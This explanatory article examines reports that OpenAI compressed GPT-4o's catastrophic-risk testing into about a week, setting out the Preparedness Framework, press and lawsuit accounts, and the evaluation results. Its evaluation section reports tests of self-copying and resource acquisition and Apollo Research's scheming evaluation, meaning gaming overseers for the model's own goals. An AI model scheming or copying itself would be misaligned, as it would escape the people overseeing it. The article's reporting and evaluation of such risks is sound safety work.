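# Reports that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o safety testing, and what they show about its priorities

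## The safety rules GPT-4o had to meet and the calendar of its launch

OpenAI released its AI model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, into one week to meet that date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of its safety teams, had already resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and critics saw the Post's report as support for his complaint.

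How far it supports him depends partly on what OpenAI had committed to do. OpenAI had largely set the rules itself, through voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 and a written testing procedure, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

*Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) describes GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") as a single neural network that takes in any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature had needed a chain of three models. GPT-4o roughly equalled GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's existing model, on English text and code, at half the price for developers, and OpenAI also made it available to free ChatGPT users. On launch day, the public got only text and image inputs and text outputs. OpenAI held back the voice features for further safety and engineering work, so the tests in May had to clear a narrower release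 than the demonstrations might suggest.

### What OpenAI promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven American companies had agreed to safeguards for AI. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the safeguards were meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted at the time that nobody could enforce them.

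OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the eight commitments, two of which bear on GPT-4o. In one, the companies promised red teaming, which means having people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They agreed to use both their own staff and independent experts, and to give particular attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself. In the other, they promised to publish a report on every significant new model, covering the safety evaluations, the important limitations and the results of the adversarial testing.

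Both promises apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples of that frontier. It is arguable whether GPT-4o qualified, because it was better than GPT-4 Turbo at vision and audio but about level with it on English text. The wording also doesn't specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each new release. This matters little, because OpenAI never used the wording to claim an exemption. On launch day it described its testing as in line with the commitments, and its spokesperson cited them again when the Post asked.

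The commitments set no minimum length for the tests and no deadline for the report. A company could therefore publish its report months after a release without clearly violating their wording. But the stated purpose of the reports is for users to understand the systems they use, and a late report does little for people already using one.

### The Preparedness Framework as a procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, is far more specific. It covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as risk that could kill or severely harm many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not cover lesser problems such as rudeness, bias or frequent errors.

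Under the framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team designs and runs the tests. Aleksander Mądry led the team when the framework came out, as he told a Senate forum that month (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*). OpenAI broke the team up in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The framework has the team test each model in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources or improve itself without human direction.

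The team gives the model two ratings in each category, each of them low, medium, high or critical. The pre-mitigation rating is for the model without safeguards. To see the worst the model can do, the team uses tailored prompts and versions specially trained for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation rating is for the model with its safeguards, which could include training it to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. The table of ratings is called the scorecard.

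OpenAI's framework does not list required tests, so an outsider has no list to check for whether OpenAI skipped one in May 2024. The framework's sample scorecard gives some examples of tests: biologists with doctorates try to write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and others with a search engine and the model; contestants in a hacking competition get the model's help; and the model writes phishing emails to see whether employees hand over their passwords. OpenAI marked every detail of that sample as illustrative. The Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, described the framework as calling for evaluators such as "post-Ph.D. professionals trained in biology". This is a little too strong, since those biologists appear only in the sample.

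The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint. The group weighs the evidence, and its chair sends a recommendation to the leadership, with copies to the board of directors and the Preparedness team. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

The advisory group cannot stop a release. OpenAI stated that its leaders may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter writer Zvi welcomed the document overall but objected to this part. He wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to hold a veto, and he compared the arrangement to the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise against flying but could not prevent it. The comparison is a strong one for a chatbot, but the influence of a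 group that can only advise depends on its analysis, so it matters how long the group gets to read the results.

The framework gives no figure for that, or for how many days the tests should take. OpenAI did foresee commercial pressure, and it planned safety drills at least once a year that would include stress-testing the organisation against "the pressures of our business or our culture". It also provided for independent audits of the scorecard tests, at intervals the advisory group would set or when the leaders or the board asked for one.

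### Two ambiguities in the wording

A model keeps changing until shortly before its release, but testers can work on earlier saved versions, called checkpoints, long before the final one exists. Whether OpenAI promised to test the version it would ship depends on the wording of the framework, which does not include the phrase "final model". OpenAI promised to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", at points "before, during, and after training", and after any doubling of effective computing power. It also promised to "run evaluations on models after they have safety mitigations in place".

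The release rule is about the score of the model OpenAI deploys, so on a strict reading that model needs a score of its own. A more lenient reading would let a late checkpoint's passing score carry over if nothing important had changed since. The strict reading seems better, if only because the rule depends on how well safeguards work, and safeguards are often among the last things a developer adjusts. OpenAI appears to have followed something close to the strict reading. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, mentions evaluations throughout training and "a final sweep before model launch".

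The framework also leaves unclear whether OpenAI would publish the scorecard. OpenAI wrote that "we will maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard", and introduced the scorecard section as the place "in which we will indicate our current assessments" for each category. Since the framework was public, a reader in December 2023 could fairly expect to see the ratings there. But the passage on who may see what covers only the board and people "within OpenAI". On the summary page that accompanied the framework, which Zvi quoted, OpenAI promised to "produce" scorecards and detailed reports, and Zvi commented that a commitment to publish the reports would be better still. These statements fall a little short of a plain promise to make the scorecard public.

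At the launch, OpenAI said that GPT-4o "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories", but did not give a rating for each. It later added a scorecard to the same page. The scorecard is dated 8 May 2024, five days before the launch.

### The release rule, with an example

The rule for release is one sentence long: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." Everything then depends on where medium ends and high begins. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. In shortened form they were these:

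| Category | Medium: OpenAI may release | High: OpenAI must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time | Finds and demonstrates valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets someone with an introductory biology course create a threat |
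| Persuasion | Persuades about as well as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Persuades as well as someone able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Model autonomy | Reliably chains varied actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work that is a real step towards improving itself |

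The gap between the columns is wide. A model that gives weapons experts meaningful help counts as medium, so the framework lets OpenAI release it.

OpenAI uses the highest of the four category ratings as the overall rating. The framework leaves this somewhat implicit, since its procedural commitments apply as soon as any one category rises. OpenAI states the rule directly in the system card, where the overall risk "is determined by the highest risk across all categories".

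Suppose a model with its safeguards on is rated low in cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy and medium in persuasion, as GPT-4o was. Its overall score is medium, because the overall score is the highest of the four ratings, and OpenAI may release it. If CBRN were high and the other three low, the overall score would be high and the model would have to wait. OpenAI could add safeguards, for instance by training the model to refuse questions about making weapons, and then test again. If the CBRN rating with safeguards fell to medium, OpenAI could release the model. The rating without safeguards would still be high, however, so OpenAI would also have to tighten security to keep the unprotected model from being stolen.

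The framework includes a similar example. The Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model is high risk for persuasion. The advisory group's chair accepts the evidence, the teams agree on safeguards, the leadership approves the plan and the board does not reverse it. The team keeps testing until the rating with safeguards is medium, and an outside auditor confirms the result before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

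Under the rule, therefore, a testing mistake could have changed whether GPT-4o was fit for release only if it hid a high risk rating. A mistake between low and medium would have made the scorecard wrong without changing the decision.

In a safety update a week after the launch, OpenAI (2024) summarized the rule, saying it would not release a model that "crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until safeguards brought the score back to medium. This must refer to models that move from medium to high, as in the framework, because a score can only come back to medium from above. The wording has confused some readers because, taken literally, it could mean that reaching medium is enough to block a release.

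These rules stayed in force for about a year after GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a second version and named o3 and o4-mini as the first models released under it. That version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaces the medium rule with one that bars the release of models with high capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

### The first big test of the framework, and the dates

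The Sun Journal text calls GPT-4o OpenAI's "first big chance to apply the framework". GPT-4 had come out before the framework existed, and GPT-4o was the first flagship model released after it, with new abilities in sound and vision and a very large audience from the first day. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists GPT-4o first among the models whose Preparedness findings the company had published. In May 2024 the procedure was five months old and still labelled a beta, which may excuse some clumsiness. Because the procedure was so new, the launch was also the first real chance to see how OpenAI would treat its own rules when it had a release date to meet.

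OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in the same week it launched GPT-4o. It had set up the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. A separate team, Preparedness, was responsible for testing GPT-4o. OpenAI also said it had begun folding Superalignment into its other research groups weeks earlier, so the team's end cannot simply be attributed to the launch.

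- **13 May 2024:** OpenAI launched GPT-4o.
- **14 May:** OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike posted "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported.
- **17 May:** News came that the Superalignment team no longer existed, in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) among other places.
- **21 May:** OpenAI said that, as it moved towards its next frontier model, it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches".
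- **12 July:** The Washington Post published its report on the test week.
- **8 August:** OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, 87 days after the launch.

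## What happened in the test week, according to each account

Almost everything known about the test week comes from anonymous sources. The Washington Post's report of 12 July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted in full, relied on three people familiar with the matter who feared retaliation. The Post also quoted an unnamed representative of the Preparedness team and, on the record, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held. Fortune and the Wall Street Journal published more that autumn, also from unnamed sources. From August 2025, lawyers for bereaved families gave a harsher account in court filings.

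### The Washington Post's report

The three sources said that OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May and that some safety staff felt pressure to hurry through the new testing procedure to meet it. The Preparedness representative provided the details of the preparations.

In April he saw that the timing would be tight and spoke to OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed on a "fallback plan": if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result would have changed which version the public got. But the plan also protected the launch date, and it could work only if the testers recognised a problem in time, which a short schedule makes harder. GPT-4o scored medium overall, so OpenAI did not need the fallback.

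A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it would have "all systems go the moment we have the model". It booked testers in several cities, which the representative said cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The representative's phrase suggests that the week was so short because the team had to wait for a finished model and the launch date did not move.

The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The representative mentioned this as part of the preparation, but it is awkward for OpenAI because it means the tight schedule limited the time for review as well as for testing.

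The evaluations then took a single week, despite complaints from employees. The Post reported that staff expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. One anonymous source said, "We basically failed at the process." Nobody in the report claimed that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous and released it anyway.

According to the Post, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices before testing on the model began. The Post did not report that the party took place before the tests ended, and the source who complained about it called it a "launch after-party". The invitations show that OpenAI was confident of launching something in May, but with the fallback plan in place, it could be confident of that without assuming the new model would pass. Still, people about to test a product can infer from an invitation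 to celebrate it which result their employer expects, and it is easy to see why one of them resented it.

The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders resigned in February, three months before the launch, so his remark is evidence about OpenAI's earlier habits but not about what happened in May.

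### OpenAI's response

Held said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and that "we recognize the launch was stressful for our teams". She said the company had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with its White House commitments, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for the process in future. The company had made much the same promise publicly on 21 May, more than seven weeks before the Post's story.

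The Preparedness representative confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week, which he said was enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". "This (was) just not the best way to do it," he said, and the team was rethinking its whole approach. He didn't think the team had skimped on the tests, and he said it had the full support of top executives. But the process had been intense, he said. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

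His two claims are compatible, since a week may be long enough to run every planned test once and still leave little time to repeat or follow up strange results. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that happened. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies.

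Held's mention of other tests also indicates that the "one week" covers only the Preparedness evaluations, the tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI did other safety work on GPT-4o, and the team had already tested an earlier version. Coverage began to blur this distinction the same day the Post's report appeared. The headline of the Washington Examiner's summary, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), could easily leave a reader thinking OpenAI did all its safety testing in seven days.

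### Fortune, the Wall Street Journal and the Google deadline

Fortune published *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) on 1 October 2024, less than a week after Murati announced that she was leaving the company. The article drew on anonymous interviews with current and former employees and other people familiar with OpenAI. One source said the teams had only nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the deadline. Another called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards".

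Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, according to the source who gave the nine-day figure. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at the safety teams' request, over the commercial teams' objections. This time she told the safety staff that the date could not change. That is broadly consistent with the Preparedness representative's account. Murati had agreed in April to a plan for swapping the model, which made it easier to refuse a delay in May.

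Nine days and one week could describe the same stretch of work, particularly if the longer figure includes some of the analysis. The Wall Street Journal had already published parts of this timeline in September, and Kahn and colleagues wrote that multiple sources had confirmed them independently. That is stronger evidence than a single report, but because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the same few people spoke to more than one newspaper.

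Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI would not move the date because it wanted to draw attention away from Google's I/O developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI knew that Google planned to announce new AI features there and tease a model with abilities like GPT-4o's, so it scheduled its own event for 13 May.

OpenAI denied this and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The denial is hard to reconcile with what its own representative had told the Post. If readiness alone had set the date, OpenAI would have waited until the team had a model and comfortable time to test it. Instead, the team spent weeks rehearsing for a date it already knew would be tight. This supports the claim that something other than testing fixed the date. Fortune's sources and the calendar together make a fairly strong case that it was Google's conference.

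Fortune's most serious claim is that OpenAI launched GPT-4o before it had entirely finished or verified its safety tests. The safety team had reached only a preliminary judgement that the model was safe, and one researcher later questioned that judgement with regard to persuasion. OpenAI replied that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and had determined that the model was safe to deploy. The scorecard is dated 8 May, which suggests that the ratings existed before the launch on 13 May. Both sides could be partly right if the team had its ratings by then but was still checking them at launch. But the Preparedness representative said the week was enough to complete the tests, and Fortune's source contradicts him.

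### How the story changed in the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the summary of their complaint in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), they alleged that Altman sped up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* quotes their claim that the earlier deadline "made proper safety testing impossible".

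The Raines' complaint sets out what they hope to prove, as their lawyers acknowledged. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group representing the family with the law firm Edelson, announced that the Raines "expect to submit evidence" that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever quit over it. The claim about Sutskever fits poorly with the Post's report that he had been absent from the company since November 2023, half a year before the launch.

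Later suits repeated the story and added to it. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which helped file seven more in November 2025, claimed that OpenAI had "purposefully compressed months of safety testing into a single week". In December, lawyers in a case about a murder and suicide in Connecticut alleged that Altman "personally overrode safety objections", Fortune (2025) reported. They also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, of approving the release while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. Neither the Post nor Fortune's 2024 article had mentioned any approval by Microsoft.

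Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint from June 2026, gives the fullest version. Carrier's daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, aged 24. According to Carrier's lawyers, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, after rigorous testing, but Altman "scrapped that plan" when he learned of Google's event. They say that when the safety team demanded more time, he "personally overruled them". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses nearly the same words. The repetition adds no evidence, since the same group was involved in both cases.

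The single week of testing, the party invitations and the remark about the after-party come from the Post, and the Google deadline matches Fortune's account. The sources of the other details are harder to trace.

Neither the Post nor Fortune reported that OpenAI had planned months of tests for GPT-4o, or a launch later in the year. The allegation that it had planned months of testing may come from Carrier's lawyers' comparison of the one week with the more than six months OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4. If so, the "months" refer to the time spent on GPT-4 rather than a plan for GPT-4o. OpenAI may still have had such a plan before April, when the Preparedness representative already knew that time would be short.

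The complaint cites no source for its claim that Altman overruled the safety team. In Fortune's account, Murati refused the request for more time on GPT-4o. The same article describes Altman pushing for a quick launch of o1 over staff objections, but OpenAI released that model four months after GPT-4o. Altman may well have been behind Murati's refusal, since he ran the company and the Post attributed the launch date to OpenAI's "leaders". But no published account of the GPT-4o launch describes him personally rejecting a request from the safety team.

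Sworn testimony has not supplied the missing details. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. The testimony damages Altman, but skipping a board's review is a different charge from cutting short a week of tests. The model may have been GPT-4 Turbo, since the Carrier complaint cites testimony by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, that Altman chose to launch that model without the board's review.

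Carrier's lawyers write that a tester "involved in the process" called the cut in testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", and that another OpenAI source recalled more thorough testing in the past. Their footnotes cite a Financial Times article from 10 April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o came out. Windows Central, reporting on that article, attributes the quotations to a person involved in testing o3, a later model that OpenAI had not yet released. The complaint therefore applies a tester's remarks about o3 to GPT-4o.

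Tech Justice Law makes a smaller mistake of the same kind when it describes the resignations that followed the GPT-4o launch. The complaint cites a Bloomberg article from November 2023 to support its claim that Altman "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches. That was before GPT-4o launched, so the article can't show that Sutskever was angry about it.

Even if the families prove every allegation about the schedule, they will still have to connect it to the deaths. The compressed evaluations covered only catastrophic risks, not how ChatGPT would treat a suicidal person over months of conversation, so another month of the same tests might not have revealed that. As Hendrix reported, the Raines contend that OpenAI judged the model's safety almost entirely on isolated prompts, although it had designed the product for long conversations. That argument fits their case better, and it would hold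 however long the tests had lasted.

Carrier's lawyers accept that ChatGPT kept replying appropriately to Alice throughout 2024. They blame later updates to GPT-4o, especially those OpenAI made in the first half of 2025. Even longer testing in May 2024 could not have covered those updates.

### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped twelve lawsuits, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge could take them over, and his order makes no findings about the launch. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to dismiss or pause a related suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling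 was also procedural and concerned the overlap with the state cases.

By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or the people around them, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' charge that OpenAI has hurried from one release to the next without enough safety testing, which is broader than the claim about GPT-4o. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco. No court appears to have ruled yet on what happened in the test week.

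| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic-risk tests took about a week, and time was tight | Agreed | OpenAI's Preparedness representative confirmed both |
| OpenAI sent out party invitations before testing began | Undisputed | The Post reported it, and OpenAI's quoted replies do not contest it |
| A week was long enough | Disputed | The representative said it was; other staff complained |
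| Google's event determined the launch date | Disputed | Fortune's sources said so; OpenAI denied it |
| OpenAI launched before it had finished and verified the tests | Disputed | Fortune's source said so; the representative said the week was enough to complete them |
| OpenAI had planned months of testing for GPT-4o | Only alleged | The lawsuits |
| Altman personally overruled the safety team | Only alleged | The lawsuits; Fortune's source named Murati |
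| Microsoft knew that OpenAI had cut the testing short | Only alleged | The December 2025 lawsuit |

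## Whether the compressed tests reached the right result

A rushed test can still give the right answer, so the complaints about the test week don't settle whether GPT-4o was safe to release. OpenAI's own Preparedness representative conceded that the process could have been better, but that doesn't show the verdict was wrong. Under the release rule, the verdict could have led to a wrong decision only if it missed a risk that should have been rated high. OpenAI later dropped "low" and "medium" from its framework because those levels had played no operational part in the work.

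Most of the public evidence comes from the GPT-4o system card. In it, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. These ratings apply to the model before safeguards, so they are, if anything, stricter than the release rule required.

### Hacking, autonomy and biology

For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a standard set of security tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and ten attempts at each task. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones (at most two tasks). It often started sensibly and then stuck with a failing strategy or missed the key insight.

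A high rating required a model to be able to attack well-defended systems without help. GPT-4o was nowhere near that, and it is hard to think of a mistake made in haste that would hide so large a gap. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, thought the test set-up sounded good, but said that better prompting and tools might have got more out of the model. He also wished OpenAI had shared some of the tasks.

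The autonomy tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave the model tasks it would need to complete to copy itself or acquire resources, such as setting up another AI model on a cloud server. The model failed all 100 end-to-end trials, though it completed some individual steps, such as logging into a virtual machine. The automatic grader mistakenly passed a few runs. In one, the model had started the right kind of web server, but without the AI model that the task required it to run. OpenAI found these errors by checking the runs by hand, which a short schedule leaves less time for. In these runs, at least, the errors made the model look more capable than it was.

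The low rating for autonomy is debatable. A model could be rated medium just for doing well-specified coding tasks on a small project, and GPT-4o solved 63% of the problems in OpenAI's research coding interview on the first try. But it solved only 19% of the real software problems in the SWE-Bench benchmark, and it failed all ten trials on machine-learning tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A high rating required open-ended, novel machine-learning work, so GPT-4o should have been rated medium at most, and OpenAI could still have released it with that rating.

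The biology result is harder to judge. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, to write questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer them using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that it had trained not to refuse. In a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI counted its most common answer over ten tries.

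OpenAI published the pass rates for the human study as a chart and didn't say how much the model had helped. Stein-Perlman read the chart as showing that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users", and found it puzzling that novices did about as well as experts. OpenAI also didn't say what score would have raised the rating from low to medium. This gap matters more than it would in cybersecurity, because a model could be rated high for giving people with basic training enough help to create a threat. Answering questions better is still far from building a working weapon, and Stein-Perlman doubted that this kind of study captures the main danger. A high rating seems unlikely, but the published results don't rule it out as firmly as they do for hacking. The framework's category also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the only tests OpenAI described in the card were biological.

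### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI ran two kinds of persuasion study. In the first, it measured how much people's political opinions changed after they read articles by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot based on it, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, that result put the text version slightly above the cutoff for medium risk.

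The second study tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Participants heard a recorded clip or had a conversation, with either a person or GPT-4o providing the voice. OpenAI measured how much their hypothetical party preferences changed.

| What participants heard | Effect straight away | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
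| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Clip of a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| Clip of GPT-4o | 6.08% | -0.72% |

GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. Most of the effect was gone within a week for both AI and human speakers. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk. A study with a follow-up a week later could not have fit within the single week of testing, and the public didn't get the voice features in May, so the text result is the one that matters for the launch.

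A safety researcher at OpenAI reportedly challenged that result. According to an anonymous source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, the researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's own threshold for persuasion, and told coworkers that it might deserve a high rating. If the researcher was right, OpenAI should not have released the model in May without further safeguards, and it might also have had to act afterwards. In the framework, OpenAI promised that if a model reached high it would "not continue with deployment" until safeguards had brought the rating down. The passage seems to have been written for unreleased models, but the natural way to apply it to GPT-4o would have been to add safeguards quickly or withdraw the model.

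OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. In saying so, OpenAI conceded that the later tests did produce higher ratings. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if someone had used the model to influence how people voted, neither the voters nor OpenAI would necessarily have noticed.

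The published studies favour OpenAI, because a high rating required a model to persuade as well as someone who can shift opinion across a whole country, and GPT-4o was roughly level with professional articles. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the later results, a description of the flaw it found in them, or the numerical thresholds it had set in advance. Without those, an outsider can't tell whether the researcher made a mistake or the first test gave the wrong result.

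OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under the framework. The 2025 version tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. To address persuasion, it instead relies on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

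Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided about this change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to make while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models approached them. An anonymous AI safety researcher found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release. If so, the disagreement over GPT-4o is less surprising, because two competent teams could easily give the same model different ratings for persuasiveness.

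### What happened outside the test week, and what came late

Before the test week, OpenAI had run Preparedness evaluations during training. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, also tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Ten started on early checkpoints, 30 worked on versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. The final phase used the voice mode in ChatGPT's iPhone app.

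OpenAI had counted more than 70 outside experts by launch day, so much of the red teaming came before the release. The work that continued into June could not have informed the May decision. But much of the red teaming concerned speech, and OpenAI had held back the voice features. Testing showed, for example, that the model occasionally started imitating the user's voice. OpenAI added a system that ends the conversation when the model's voice changes. It also trained the model to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice, which raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. Releasing text first gave OpenAI more time for fixes like these.

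But red teaming cannot replace the Preparedness evaluations. People trying to get a model to produce erotic content or conspiracy theories, or to copy someone's voice, can find many faults without learning whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

Independent checks on the model's autonomy came only after the text launch. METR ran a simple agent based on GPT-4o through 77 long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared its performance with that of people given different time limits. In another version of the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI gives the number as 86 and adds that METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the work under 7 August 2024, the day before the card came out.

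Apollo Research, which OpenAI also brought in, tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need to scheme, meaning to game its human overseers to reach a goal of its own. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o did well at answering questions about what other people believe, but passed only the easy versions of tasks that required it to act on such reasoning. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

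Both assessments support the low rating for autonomy, but they came too late to affect the launch. Stein-Perlman called them better than nothing and said evaluation before deployment would be much better.

OpenAI was also late to publish the ratings. Stein-Perlman complained after the launch that it had published neither the scorecard nor the evaluations behind it. He read the framework as an explicit commitment to publish the scorecard, though its wording is a little weaker than that. He also wondered whether OpenAI had decided between low and medium in some categories, but the scorecard's date suggests that it had. OpenAI published the system card 87 days after the launch, and Stein-Perlman welcomed it. The delay has no bearing on whether the ratings were right, but until the card came out, outsiders had no results to check for a model that OpenAI was offering to free ChatGPT users.

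### Whether a tested earlier version would have been enough

Despite these complaints, Stein-Perlman did not think that rushing the final test was necessarily a serious problem. He argued that a developer can rely on a safety margin if it has tested a recent version of the model and can reasonably estimate how much the model could still improve before release. If that version's score plus the largest plausible improvement is still below the dangerous level, the final model is safe enough to release without its own test. This requires the developer to set its warning level well below the dangerous level and to test often enough that no model can go from below the first to above the second between tests. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic's safety policy was designed this way.

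OpenAI's framework had no buffer below its release limit, and the limit applied to the model OpenAI deployed. Stein-Perlman later acknowledged that the wording might not strictly require a test of every final model, but he thought this mostly didn't matter because OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o itself. A safety margin might excuse another company's hurried final test, but that excuse fits OpenAI poorly because it relied on the final test and then allowed a week for it.

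One reply to Stein-Perlman was that developers should test final models anyway, because observing a model directly requires fewer assumptions than drawing conclusions from an earlier version. An earlier version might also have had most of its general training but still lack much of the later training that shapes how it responds, which can change what it can do. Stein-Perlman asked whether a hurried test of the final model was really better than an unhurried test of one that was 90% finished.

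OpenAI did some of each, since it had already tested its fallback version before the compressed week. Even a "final" version can change. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, for the model it released that September, warns that the exact scores of the version in use may differ slightly because of updates and final settings.

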